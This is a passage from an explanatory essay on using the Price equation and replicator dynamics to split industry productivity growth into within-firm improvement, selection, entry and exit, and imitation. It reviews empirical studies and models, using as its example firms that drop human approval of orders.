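| Entry | New (D) | Σs′(z′ − z̄) | 0.14 |
| Exit | Closed (B) | −Σs(z − z̄) | −0.12 |

Exit is an extreme case of selection, in which a firm closes and its relative fitness is zero. Setting w = 0 in the covariance gives exactly the exit formula, but there is no equivalent for entry.

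Firm B's closure lowers the average in this accounting because B's productivity of 12 was above the starting average of 11.6, even though the firm that entered as B left was more productive than B. Holm mentions a proposal by the economists John Baldwin and Wulong Gu to compare entrants with the firms that close. With B's productivity as the benchmark, entry contributes 0.10, exit nothing, and selection between A and C 0.35. The total is still 1.075 because shares always add up to 1, so any benchmark cancels out. But the combined contribution of entry and exit rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so a claim about how much new firms matter can depend heavily on the benchmark.

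The result can also depend on what counts as a new firm. Holm's Danish data leave out firms with fewer than eight full-time workers, so a firm counts as new when it reaches eight, even if it has existed for years.

The length of the period also affects the results. Suppose two firms each have half the market and a productivity of 10. In the first year, one of them raises its productivity to 12. In the second year, its share grows to 60%. Annual measurements give a within-firm effect of 1 in the first year and a selection effect of 0.2 in the second. A single measurement over the two years gives a within-firm effect of 1.2 and a selection effect of zero, because the firms were equally productive at the start. Holm expects longer periods to show weaker selection for this reason. He also expects them to show stronger entry effects, because many unproductive entrants will have closed before the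 final measurement.

### From genetics to economics

Price published the equation in 1970 in a short paper about genes and extended it in 1972. His more general account of selection, which was not limited to biology, appeared in 1995, twenty years after his death.

The equation was slow to catch on. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton helped get the 1970 paper into *Nature* and taught the method to students, few of whom seemed to appreciate it. By 1973, Price himself was disappointed. He told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

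His complaint applies to firms as well, because the selection effect is the product of the slope of relative fitness on z and the variance of z. The three-firm industry would have the same selection effect of 0.25 if its productivities were twice as spread out and growth responded a quarter as strongly. The slope must therefore be measured separately to show how strongly competition acts against unproductive firms.

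Economists reached similar results before most of them had heard of Price. Andersen points to a footnote in Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, where they report that average unit cost in their model falls at a rate set by the variance of unit costs. They checked this because of the parallel with Fisher. In 2002, Metcalfe remarked that evolutionary economists had been using the Price equation for years "without realising it".

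Two economists then brought the equation into the field explicitly. Knudsen (2004), in *General selection theory and economic evolution*, linked it to the distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which compete. A routine is a natural candidate for the replicator and a firm for the interactor. Andersen presented the equation as a general tool for studying industries in his working paper and in *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004). He recommended it mainly for short-term change within an industry, and showed that one can apply it again to the within-firm effect, for example across a firm's plants.

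Ten years later, Holm still found many papers about the method but few that applied it to data. Yet studies that break down productivity growth were already common, and Holm showed that Foster and colleagues' method is the Price equation with entry, exit and the separate cross effect.

### Whether an identity can explain anything

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued for two decades that researchers read too much into the Price equation. Because the equation is an identity, it holds whatever happened, so its truth is not evidence for any explanation of why it happened. To illustrate this, van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, rewrites the selection effect using Planck's constant and the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, which produces an equation that is as true as Price's but useless.

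Van Veelen's criticism is mainly about the slope. In the three-firm industry, the variance of productivity is 3.64, so the slope is 0.25/3.64, or about 0.07. Each extra unit of productivity was associated with roughly 7 points of extra growth, but one large contract for firm C could have produced that figure. Even though the data cover every firm in the industry, three firms are too few to show how productivity affects growth in general.

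More data would not help either if the fitted line has the wrong shape. Suppose firms grow by 4% a year if managers approve no orders, 6% if they approve half, and 4% if they approve all. More approval then goes with faster growth in an industry where every firm approves none or half, and with slower growth in one where every firm approves half or all. The Price equation holds in both industries, but neither slope is a fixed effect of approval. Van Veelen derives a separate version of the equation for each statistical model, such as one with a squared term, and recommends choosing between the models with ordinary statistical tests. Andersen and Holm's regression on squared distance from the average addresses the same problem.

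In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen concluded that the equation is so general that its terms lose their meaning. Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues (2023) debated this conclusion in *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* without settling it. Van Veelen, who took part, argued that a way of splitting up change cannot be tautological, general and meaningful at once. William Godsoe replied that subtracting last year's population from this year's is also an identity that predicts nothing, yet nobody calls the result meaningless. Werner Ulrich and Nicholas Gotelli argued that the sizes of the parts are informative even though the parts add up to the total change by definition.

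This reply is convincing when the goal is to measure industries. Before anyone looked at the data, the three-firm industry's gain could have come entirely from selection or entirely from improvements inside firms. To use the equation, a researcher must say which firms are in the population, how to weight them and when to measure them, and must account for the whole change. *Price's equation made clear*, by the biologist Andy Gardner, likewise argues that critics who call the equation useless misunderstand how researchers use it.

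Baravalle, Roffé and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Value of Price* that the Price equation describes evolution but does not explain it by itself. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if the researcher adds an explicit model of what causes what.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the algebra contributes little to such a model. The Price equation is a version of the product rule for differences, Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb, which changes one factor at a time. Labour economists use the same rule to split the pay gap between two groups into, for example, a part due to differences in education and a part due to different pay for the same education. The second part might reflect discrimination, but the arithmetic cannot establish that it does.

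If the three firms' shares had moved as they did but no firm had changed its productivity, average productivity would have risen by 0.25. This is the selection effect, which differs from the total effect of competition. If firm A improved because it was losing customers to firm C, competition also caused part of the within-firm effect. If C grew only because a large customer happened to be nearby, the selection effect would still be positive, even though C's productivity had nothing to do with its growth.

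### Why last year's split is not a forecast

A measured selection effect may not recur every year, even if productivity stops changing inside the firms after the first year and each firm keeps growing at its original rate. In the three-firm industry, selection would add 0.25 to average productivity each year if the effect stayed constant.

| Year | Selection effect in that year | Average productivity at year end |
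|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 13.7 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 15.3 |
| 21 | 0.02 | 15.9 |

The selection effect rises at first, as the productive firm C gains weight, then fades as C takes over the market. A forecast of 0.25 a year would be too low at first, but by year 16 it would put the industry's average productivity above 16, the productivity of its best firm.

The Price equation gives next year's average but not next year's covariance, which is required to calculate the average for the year after. Applying the equation to the variance does not solve this, because it leads to the same chain of higher moments as Fisher's principle. *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics* (2023) describes the equation as "dynamically insufficient" for this reason.

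Steven Frank and van Veelen, who disagree about much else, agree that the problem is the missing assumptions, not the equation. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Frank points out that the equation can be carried forward as well as any other method in population genetics if it starts from the same assumptions. For example, year 21 in the table above could be calculated only because the firms had fixed growth rates and productivities, and the replicator equation supplied the new shares.

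Without such a model, a projection needs the covariance to stay roughly stable. That requires a steady link between productivity and growth, and enough new differences between firms to replace those that selection uses up. Andersen argues that the link may change as a market fills, because selection favours firms that expand quickly while there is plenty of room to grow, but favours firms that are finely adapted to competition once the market is crowded. A method of ordering that helps a firm expand in a young market might therefore give it little advantage later.

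In an industry with few firms, even a correct model of average growth can give the wrong expected change in market shares. Van Veelen imagines two parents, one with a certain gene and one without it. The parent without it has either no offspring or two, and the parent with it has either one or three, with equal chances. Putting the average numbers of offspring into the Price equation predicts that the gene's share will rise by 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. But averaging the change in share over the four possible outcomes gives a rise of 23 points. The gap disappears in very large populations, where chance evens out, but many industries have only a handful of large firms.

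## How much productivity growth comes from selection

Since the early 1990s, economists have used records of individual factories and firms to split productivity growth in this way for many industries. Most find that firms' own improvements contribute far more than shifts in market share between surviving firms. Estimates of the contribution from entry and exit range from almost nothing to more than all of an industry's growth.

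### Where to put the cross effect

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied their version of the method to American factories. The factories' multifactor productivity (or total factor productivity), which compares output with labour, capital and materials combined, rose by about 10% between 1977 and 1987. The table splits this rise using the notation of the Price equation, where z is productivity.

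| Effect | Formula | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Within-factory | ΣsΔz | 48% |
| Between-factory | Σ(s′ − s)(z − z̄) | −8% |
| Cross | Σ(s′ − s)Δz | 34% |
| Entry and exit | Σs′(z′ − z̄) − Σs(z − z̄) | 26% |

The first three rows cover factories that operated in both years. In the last row, the first sum covers new factories and the second covers those that closed.

The cross effect is positive when the factories that improve also gain share. The Price equation includes it in the within-firm effect. Luna, de Souza Luz and colleagues (2015) defend this in *Changes in labour productivity from an evolutionary perspective*, arguing that firms' efforts to innovate interact strongly with changes in the market. With the cross effect included, improvements inside factories account for 82% of American productivity growth. If the cross effect counts as reallocation instead, they account for 48%.

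Each rule measures something different. If factories had improved as they did but kept their old shares, the within-factory effect would have been the same 48%. If shares had changed as they did but no surviving factory had improved, the between-factory effect would have lowered productivity slightly. The remaining 34% depended on both improvement and expansion, so no calculation can assign it wholly to either.

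A common compromise is to average the two years' shares and productivities, which gives half of the cross effect to each side. The next table shows how much growth comes from inside factories under each rule. It also includes labour productivity, measured as output per hour worked.

| Productivity measure | Shares based on | Price equation | Cross effect split | Cross effect counted as reallocation |
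|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor | Output | 82% | 65% | 48% |
| Labour | Output | 82% | 64% | 45% |
| Labour | Hours worked | 63% | 70% | 77% |

In the last row, the Price equation gives the lowest figure because the cross effect is negative. Many factories raised output per hour while cutting hours, and so lost share of the workforce. The average American steelworker, for example, worked at a mill with 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985.

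Errors in the data can produce the same pattern. Suppose a factory never changes, but its recorded output is 10% too high in the first year. Its productivity and output share both seem to fall, which creates a positive cross effect. The factory also looks like a productive one losing share, so selection seems negative. If its recorded hours are too high in the first year instead, it looks like an unproductive factory losing share of the workforce, and selection seems positive. Averaging the two years reduces the effect of these errors, so there is good reason to prefer the middle column, although averaging can also hide real differences between the measures.

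How the cross effect is classified matters even more over short periods. Between 1977 and 1982, multifactor productivity rose by only 2.7%, and the cross effect was 116% of that rise. Improvements inside factories therefore account for 107% of growth if they include the cross effect, as in the Price equation, and −9% if the cross effect counts as reallocation.

A method by Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes avoids the cross effect by comparing factories within a single year. It measures how far the share-weighted average of productivity exceeds the simple average, which shows whether more productive factories tend to be larger. On a logarithmic scale, this gap grew from 0.11 to 0.15 in the American data between 1977 and 1987, while average output per hour rose by 0.25. About a sixth of the growth therefore came from a closer match between size and productivity. This could reflect selection, but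 the gap would also grow if large factories improved faster than small ones.

### Surviving firms in four countries

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) applied one method to about 36,000 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US. The data cover 2000 to 2007, except for Germany, where they start in 2001. They used employment shares and split the cross effect equally. They could not tell true entry and exit from missing records, so their figures cover only surviving firms.

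| Country | Selection's share of productivity growth in the median sector |
|---|---|
| France | 10% |
| US | 9% |
| UK | 6% |
| Germany | −1% |

Selection was no stronger in the UK and the US than in France and Germany, although many people regard UK and US markets as more competitive. Its strength also did not depend consistently on the type of industry. In textiles, selection accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, it accounted for 51% in the UK and about −3% in Germany.

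A rough calculation from these figures implies that more productive firms grow only slightly faster than their rivals. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year and selection accounts for a tenth of that, or 0.3 points. Dosi and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the logarithm of productivity in France and Germany, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing the selection effect by this variance gives the slope of firm growth on log productivity, 0.003/0.25, or 0.012. A firm twice as productive as its rival would then grow only about 0.8 points a year faster. A practice that doubled productivity and had no other advantage would need more than 500 years to take over.

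This slope averages over firms that may not compete with each other, so it probably understates selection within a single market. But it is close to the bottom of the range of 0.01 to 0.15 that Biondi and colleagues found for employment growth in Europe.

### Growth follows improvement

Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether productive firms grow faster. They regressed each firm's sales growth on its productivity in the same year and the year before, and on its average productivity over time. They included the average to keep the lasting differences between firms that fixed effects discard.

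In the median sector, the coefficient was about 0.2 for current productivity and about −0.2 for the previous year's. The two effects cancel for a firm that is always 10% more productive than its rivals, so it grows no faster than they do. A firm that becomes 10% more productive grows about 2 percentage points faster in that year, then returns to its usual rate.

Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variance in firms' growth in the median sector of each country. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. Other lasting differences between firms, which the data could not identify, explained more than productivity did.

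These results fit the equilibrium models described earlier, in which productivity determines size, better than they fit the replicator equation. If the autonomous firms in the ten-firm industry became 10% more productive and the coefficients applied to them, their share would rise from 20% to about 20.3% and then stop.

As in the study of new American firms, the link between growth and changes in productivity may come partly from how the two are measured. Dosi and colleagues checked whether past growth predicted later productivity and found little reason to worry, but this check cannot detect an effect within the same year. They suggest that productivity levels seem not to matter because firms in the same industry, like Fiat and Ferrari, often serve separate markets, whereas a firm that improves can still take customers from its direct rivals.

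### Brazil and the role of firm size

Two Brazilian studies used the Price equation itself. In the first, Luna and colleagues found that output per worker in manufacturing rose by 8.1% between 2007 and 2011, with 1% of the rise coming from selection and 99% from the within effect. But they compared narrow industries rather than firms, so if an efficient shoemaker took customers from an inefficient one, the gain would count as an improvement within the shoe industry. The 1% therefore means that employment hardly moved towards more productive industries, but it doesn't measure how strongly firms competed.

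Their results by sector also show that percentages can mislead when total growth is close to zero. In chemicals, selection added 0.7 points a year to productivity growth while changes inside industries subtracted 0.5, so selection supplied 350% of a total of only 0.2 points.

*Survival of the fittest or does size matter* (Luna, Hiratuka and Haddad Netto, 2016) used data on individual firms in manufacturing (1996 to 2011) and services (1998 to 2011). The sample included only surviving firms with at least 30 employees in manufacturing or 20 in services. Selection contributed little to productivity growth among firms with 100 or more employees, but much more among smaller ones.

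This does not necessarily mean that small manufacturers competed harder with each other. The study compared each firm with the average for its whole sector, and large manufacturers produced about four times as much per worker as small ones. If small firms as a group lost share to large ones, the study would record positive selection among small firms, even if the most productive of them did no better than the rest. The problem is less serious in services, where average productivity differed little by size.

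Dosi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they measured shifts in share separately among firms with fewer than 250 employees and among larger ones. Selection made up a larger part of the smaller firms' contribution in 18 of 20 British sectors and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only slightly more than half of the sectors in France and Germany. Small firms may face stronger selection because they have less access to credit, as Luna and colleagues suggest for Brazil, but neither study tests this explanation.

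The Brazilian firm data also show that the within-firm effect is not all learning. Among small and medium-sized manufacturers, it was mostly negative before 2003 and positive during the boom that followed. A factory that keeps its staff through a slump produces less per worker, even though their skills haven't changed. When orders return, its productivity recovers without any innovation.

### Entry, exit and the length of the period

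Studies that measure growth over one year usually find that entry and exit matter little, partly because few firms open or close in a year. In American manufacturing, factories that closed within a year employed about 2% of workers at the start, and new ones employed about 1% at the end. Over ten years, the shares were 28% and 26%.

Measuring over a longer period also gives new factories more time to improve and the weakest of them more time to fail. Foster and colleagues followed factories that opened between 1972 and 1977. Those that closed by 1987 had started with output per hour about 17% below that of established factories. The survivors had started about 6% below, and by 1987 the gap was less than 2%. The entry effect measured over ten years therefore combines selection among new factories with learning by the survivors.

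The study's most stable result is that entry and exit supplied between 25% and 31% of productivity growth over the decade to 1987, whichever measure the researchers used. Entry and exit tended to supply a larger share of growth in periods that included a downturn, and so did shifts between surviving factories when the cross effect was split.

Entry and exit can matter much more outside manufacturing. In American car repair, output per worker rose by 2.4% between 1987 and 1992, and entry and exit added 2.7 points, more than the whole rise. New repair shops were about 7% less productive than established ones had been in 1987, but the shops that closed had been about 16% less productive. The industry's average rose mainly because very unproductive shops closed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* that nearly all of the productivity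 growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones.

Results for retailing depend heavily on whether the unit is a shop or a firm. When a chain opens a branch and an independent shop nearby closes, a study of shops records entry and exit, while a study of firms records the growth of the chain and the exit of the independent firm.

### Revenue and physical output

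Most of these studies measure output as sales adjusted by an industry-wide price index, which does not correct for price differences between firms. Suppose an established factory makes 100 units per worker and sells them at 10 each, while a new one makes 110 and sells them at 9. The new factory is 10% more productive in physical terms, but it looks 1% less productive because its revenue per worker is 990, compared with 1,000 at the established factory.

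Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Factories with higher physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge more. New producers charged less than established ones, so earlier studies had understated both the efficiency of new producers and the contribution of entry to productivity growth.

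Revenue also reflects both efficiency and demand. A factory may survive because it produces cheaply or because customers will pay more for its product. The 2008 study found that both help a factory survive, and that research based on revenue had understated both effects. Selection on profitability may therefore be stronger than the weak selection on measured productivity suggests, although the flat relationship between profit and growth in Italy and France makes this less certain.

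### The usual ratio of learning to selection

Among surviving manufacturers, changes inside firms typically contribute about nine times as much to productivity growth as selection does. If entry and exit count as selection, the ratio over a decade in American manufacturing is closer to two to one. Selection is strongest where many weak businesses close, as in car repair and retailing.

The firm data behind these estimates end in 2011 or earlier. Biondi and colleagues find that European firms have become less responsive to productivity, so selection between surviving firms may be even weaker now, at least there.

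The ratio for a particular practice could be quite different. A researcher could measure it by applying the Price equation with z equal to 1 for autonomous firms and 0 for approving ones, which makes the average of z the practice's market share. Suppose that share rises from 20% to 25% because existing autonomous firms gain one percentage point and an approving firm with 4% of the market drops its rule. Switching then contributes four times as much as selection, even if no firm's productivity has changed.

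## How imitation and differential growth combine

Profit can spread a practice through both growth and copying, because profitable firms have more money to expand and also attract imitators. One equation can therefore describe both processes.

### One equation for both

Let the profit gap Δπ be the profitability of autonomous firms minus that of approving ones. With a pass-through of β, the growth gap is βΔπ. Growth alone then changes the autonomous share x at the rate x(1 − x)βΔπ.

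To add imitation, suppose each firm compares itself with a rival μ times a year and is more likely to look at a large rival than a small one, in proportion to market share. An approving firm then looks at an autonomous one with probability x, and switches with probability kΔπ. Approving firms produce a fraction 1 − x of the output, so copying adds x(1 − x)μkΔπ a year. The total is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(β + μk)Δπ

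Suppose the profit gap is 10 percentage points and β is 0.3. Each firm looks at a rival once every two years, so μ is 0.5, and one in five firms that see a 10-point gap switch, so k is 2. Growth then contributes 3% a year and copying 10%. In the ten-firm industry, the autonomous share initially rises by 2.1 points a year, of which 0.5 comes from growth and 1.6 from copying. The takeover time is about 34 years, compared with 146 for growth alone and 44 for copying alone.

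This works even if firms judge profits inaccurately. In many models of imitation, a firm sometimes copies a less profitable rival by mistake. If 60% of the approving firms that look at an autonomous rival switch, and 40% of the autonomous firms that look at an approving rival switch back, the net effect is the same 20%.

The speed of copying is limited because the probability that a firm switches cannot exceed one. Even if every approving firm switched as soon as it looked at an autonomous rival, copying would add only μ to the speed of the takeover. If firms made one comparison every two years and growth added the same 3%, the takeover would still last about 8 years.

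The speed of copying also depends on which rivals firms look at. Half the firms in the ten-firm industry are autonomous, but they produce only 20% of its output. If managers noticed small rivals as readily as large ones, an approving firm would look at an autonomous one more than half the time, and copying would start out more than twice as fast.

### Telling copying from growth

The joint equation gives the same logistic curve as growth alone, with β + μk in place of β. So a practice whose share follows such a curve with a speed of 13% a year could be spreading entirely by growth, entirely by copying, or by any mixture of the two.

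Firm-level data can separate imitation from differential growth, because growth enters the Price equation through the selection effect and switching enters through the within-firm effect. In the joint model, the ratio of the within-firm effect to the selection effect is μk/β, whatever the practice's current share or the size of the profit gap. If switching contributes four times as much as selection and β is 0.3, then μk is 1.2.

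That figure is too high if some managers dropped approval without copying anyone. One way to check is to track the firms that still require approval. The fraction of them that switches each year should rise as autonomous operation becomes more common if they are copying rivals, but it need not rise if they are deciding independently.

### How quickly firms copy

In 1961, the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations spread in four industries. As Metcalfe recounts in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took 5 to 10 years on average, and in many cases longer, for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation.

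Mansfield assumed that the fraction of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many already have, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. With a mathematical approximation, this gives a logistic curve, which Mansfield fitted to each of 12 innovations to compare how fast they spread. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. The durability of existing equipment, the growth of the adopting firms and the business cycle added nothing useful. Because the sample is so small, the result is better evidence that profit matters than of how much it matters. It also provides little evidence about profitable practices that never spread.

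Mansfield counted firms rather than output, so an expanding firm still counts as one, and these speeds mostly measure copying. If a practice starts with 5% of firms and reaches half of them in 5 to 10 years, its logistic speed is about 29% to 59% a year. With a pass-through of 0.3, growth alone would need a profit gap of roughly 100 to 200 percentage points to match that.

A firm that has begun using an innovation may take years to adopt it fully. Mansfield found that, of 30 randomly chosen American railroads, more than 70% took over eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives, and 10% took more than 14. If an industry's firms are the same size and half of them use a practice for half their output, the practice accounts for 25% of the industry's output. Dropping an approval rule requires no new equipment, so it could happen faster, but a firm might still drop the rule for small orders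 first and keep it for large ones.

### Copying narrows the differences between firms

Imitation spreads a practice while reducing the advantage of the firms that already had it. With growth alone and a profit gap of 10 points, the five autonomous firms in the ten-firm industry would go from 20% of the market to 90% in about 119 years. If other firms also copied them, autonomous operation would reach 90% in about 28 years, but the original five would have only about 28% of the market. Firms that used to require approval would produce the rest.

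The 28% follows from the two speeds. The original firms gain share only by growing, and they do so 3/13 as fast as the practice spreads. The practice's share rises 4.5-fold, so theirs rises by a factor of 4.5^(3/13), or about 1.4. These figures treat copying as smooth, but with only five approving firms it would happen in jumps.

Imitation also limited concentration in Nelson and Winter's simulations by narrowing the differences between firms. Firms in the model spend money for a chance to copy the best technique in use, and they adopt it only if it is better than their own. Profitable firms expand, but those with a large market share restrain their growth.

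If firms only imitated one another, the differences between them would eventually disappear and selection would stop. In *Schumpeterian dynamics*, Iwai (1984) therefore modelled imitation together with innovation, and the second instalment added firm growth and economic selection. In *Schumpeterian Dynamics*, Iwai (1998) returned to the second model and showed that the industry approaches a state in which individual firms keep changing but the relative spread of efficiency stays the same. The industry therefore never settles on a single best technology, and some firms always earn more than the normal rate of profit.

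New methods keep arriving before firms have finished copying the old ones. If each new method and its successors together take 34 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market, and a better method appears every ten years, three or four such takeovers will be under way at any time. Polterovich and Henkin (1989), in *An Evolutionary Model with Interaction between Development and Adoption of New Technologies*, reached a similar result with an equation for the whole distribution of efficiency. From any finite starting point, the distribution converges to a logistic wave that moves towards higher efficiency.

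König, Lorenz and Zilibotti (2016), in *Innovation vs. imitation and the evolution of productivity distributions*, explain what keeps the spread of productivity constant. In their model, productivity is a ladder. A firm that does its own research climbs one rung with probability p. A firm that imitates picks another firm at random and, if that firm is higher up, tries to climb towards it one rung at a time. Each step succeeds with probability q, and the attempt ends at the first failure.

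| What firms do | Long-run differences in productivity |
|---|---|
| All innovate | Grow without limit |
| All imitate | Disappear, as every firm reaches the level of the initial leader |
| Some always innovate and the rest always imitate | Grow without limit |
| Every firm can switch between the two | Settle at a constant spread, if imitation is effective enough |

In the third case, unlucky innovators fall further and further behind because they never copy anyone. In the fourth, a firm that falls behind can catch up by imitating. The spread stays constant even when firms choose at random between innovating and imitating, though productivity then grows more slowly.

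König and colleagues fitted the model to data on 17,404 French firms from 1995 to 2003 and estimated p = 0.0049 and q = 0.106. With these values, an attempt to copy a firm three rungs higher would gain an average of 0.12 rungs, about 24 times as much as an attempt to innovate, but would close the gap only about once in 840 tries. A firm does better by innovating only when almost no firms are ahead of it to copy (by a rough calculation, fewer than one in twenty).

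The model fit the data only if copying was imperfect. If firms could copy a better rival completely, the model could match the spread of productivity only by predicting growth that was too fast. *From Imitation to Innovation*, by Konig, Song and colleagues, presents a later model that also fits data on Chinese firms from 2007 to 2012 well.

These models leave out much of what the replicator equation describes. In the 2016 model, a firm's size is proportional to its productivity, so it gains share only while it improves faster than others. That agrees with Dosi and colleagues' finding that growth follows changes in productivity rather than its level. But the French data include only firms present throughout the period, so the fit does not test the model on entry and exit. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager found in *Innovation and Imitation* (2020) that in models with a limited number of firms, chance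 can occasionally open a wide gap between the leader and the least productive firm. If firms that fall too far behind must close, the number of firms fluctuates instead.

### Copying one part at a time

The account so far assumes that a firm copies a practice in full. But the firm may miss a hidden part, such as the automated checks that make it safe to drop approval, and its departments may copy different rivals. *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022), an early version of a model by Srinivas Arigapudi and colleagues, gives the example of a new company that takes its governance from one firm, brand management from a second and marketing from a third.

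The latest version, in *Combinator Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can block a better practice. Its example has two parts, which here could be the approval rule and the automated checks. A firm with approval and no checks earns 5. A firm that either drops approval or adds checks, but not both, earns 1, because its orders go unchecked or two systems do the same job. A firm that makes both changes earns 6.

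If firms copy a rival's whole bundle, the better bundle takes over. But suppose a fraction r of the firms revising their methods copy each part from a separately chosen rival. While the new bundle is rare, these firms almost never pick up both new parts together. Only the remaining 1 − r, which copy whole bundles, can reproduce it reliably, and they favour it by 6 to 5. The new bundle therefore spreads only if 1.2 × (1 − r) is greater than 1, that is, if r is below one sixth. Above that, it dies out.

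If every firm copies part by part, the better bundle can still win if it starts out common enough. When its two new parts are equally common and distributed independently, the bundle wins only if more than 4/9 of firms (about 44%) already use each part.

Part-by-part copying can also preserve badly matched combinations. In another of Arigapudi and colleagues' examples, matched bundles earn 8 and mismatched ones 6, but each part earns an average of 7 across the firms that use it, so no department sees a reason to change and half the firms remain mismatched. In a third example, a versatile part works fairly well with anything, while a specialised one works very well in the right combination and badly otherwise. The versatile part takes over when more than a quarter of revising firms copy part by part.

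The model probably overstates the problem for firms that can undo a mistake. Its firms keep whatever combination of practices they assemble until their next revision, even if their profits fall from 5 to 1, whereas Nelson and Winter's firms reject changes that make them worse off. Growth avoids the problem because an expanding firm extends all its practices together. A practice that is hard to copy could therefore spread mainly through growth, though slowly.

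Some evidence suggests that valuable practices spread slowly. Arigapudi and colleagues cite a 2013 field experiment in Indian textile plants by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that better management can greatly raise productivity but spreads slowly. In Kenya, *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture* (2026) followed farmers for six seasons after randomly inviting them to trials of different combinations of inputs. Know-how grew fastest among skilled farmers who experimented the most, but they also made new mistakes. Adoption rose steadily despite several seasons without positive profits, so the joint equation's assumption that firms switch in proportion to the profit gap will not always hold. Farmers may have expected profits later, as a firm might when it drops approval before its automated checks work well.

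### When copying changes the alternative

The joint equation also assumes a constant profit gap. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) study a case in which copying changes the gap by eroding the skills that made the alternative profitable. They model individual workers and call those who work without AI "autonomous", but "unaided" is clearer because "autonomous" means almost the reverse when it describes AI operation.

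An unaided worker's payoff is proportional to skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards a minimum when the worker relies on AI. The payoff from using AI falls as more people use it, because their work becomes more alike. Workers compare payoffs and imitate each other, which gives the same x(1 − x) term as the joint equation. They also occasionally switch regardless of payoff.

Suppose the minimum skill is zero, unaided work pays an amount equal to skill, and using AI pays 0.6 − 0.25x, where x is the fraction of workers using it. If nobody uses AI, unaided workers have full skill and earn 1, so AI's payoff of 0.6 attracts few imitators. If everyone has used AI for a long time, it pays only 0.35, but a worker who gave it up would start with no skill and earn nothing. Low and high adoption can therefore both persist with the same technology.

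Reversing the change can be much harder than starting it. In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, a population with low adoption switches to high adoption when the basic benefit of AI (0.6 above) rises to about 0.925. It switches back only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. More varied AI output would make high adoption even harder to reverse, because users would lose less from producing similar work.

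These thresholds assume that people change strategy much faster than their skills change, so AI users and unaided workers have similar skills. If people rarely switch, those who still work unaided stay skilled and keep earning well, which makes the population less likely to move together to high adoption. But the population can then split into highly skilled unaided workers and others who depend on AI. The model is theoretical, and experiments so far have mostly measured short-term effects on skill.

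A similar process could affect firms that stop requiring approval, if their managers lose practice at judging orders. Such a firm might bring back its approval rule after seeing a rival with skilled reviewers earn more, but copying the rule would not restore its managers' judgement.

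## When a practice's advantage depends on how common it is

Most of the calculations so far have held the growth gap constant. But a practice's fitness may change with how common the practice is, which is called frequency dependence. A practice may be most profitable while few firms use it, or profitable only once many do. As a result, two practices may share a market indefinitely, or a practice that would do well if it were common may never spread.

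### A stable mix

In the simplest version, the growth gap falls in a straight line as the practice's market share x rises:

d(x) = a − bx

Here a is the gap when the practice is very rare, and b is how far the gap falls as the share goes from zero to 100%. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − bx)

The share stops changing when the gap is zero, at x = a/b. If a is positive but smaller than b, this point lies between zero and 100%. The share rises below this point because the gap is positive, and falls above it because the gap is negative, so the two practices coexist. If a is at least as large as b, the practice takes over, and if a is zero or negative, it dies out.

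Suppose a is 0.06 and b is 0.10. Autonomous firms grow 6 percentage points a year faster than approving firms when autonomy is rare, 1 point faster when it has half the market, and 4 points slower when it is nearly universal. Autonomy's market share settles at 60%.

Early data would give a misleading forecast. At a share of 20%, the gap is 4 points, so the 4.4/d rule predicts a takeover time of 110 years. But autonomous operation never reaches 90%, and going from 20% to 50% takes about 61 years, compared with 35 if the gap had stayed at 4 points.

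Data from the settled market could also be misleading. Both groups of firms grow at the same rate there, so approval would seem to make no difference to growth. But if a new law cut the autonomous share to 30%, the remaining autonomous firms would again grow 3 points faster than their rivals.

If growth and copying both respond to the same profit gap, both stop when that gap reaches zero. Copying therefore gets the industry to the same mix of practices as growth alone would, but sooner.

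### Thresholds and increasing returns

Reversing the signs gives d(x) = −a + bx, so the practice does badly when rare and well when common. With the same numbers, the gap is again zero at 60%, but this point is now a threshold. At 59%, autonomous firms grow slightly more slowly than the rest and their share starts to fall towards zero, while at 61% they grow slightly faster and eventually take over.

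The advantage of ordering without human approval could depend on how common it is if suppliers' systems were designed for orders signed by a person. The first autonomous firms would have to pay for special arrangements. Once most buyers ordered without approval, suppliers might design their systems for unsigned orders and charge extra for signed ones.

Selection cannot raise a practice above the threshold, but a single firm's decision might. If autonomous operation had 20% of the market and a firm with 45% dropped its approval rule, the share would jump to 65% and keep rising. The threshold can also move. If better software cut *a* from 6 points to 1, the threshold would fall from 60% to 10%, and a practice with 20% of the market would start gaining share instead of losing it.

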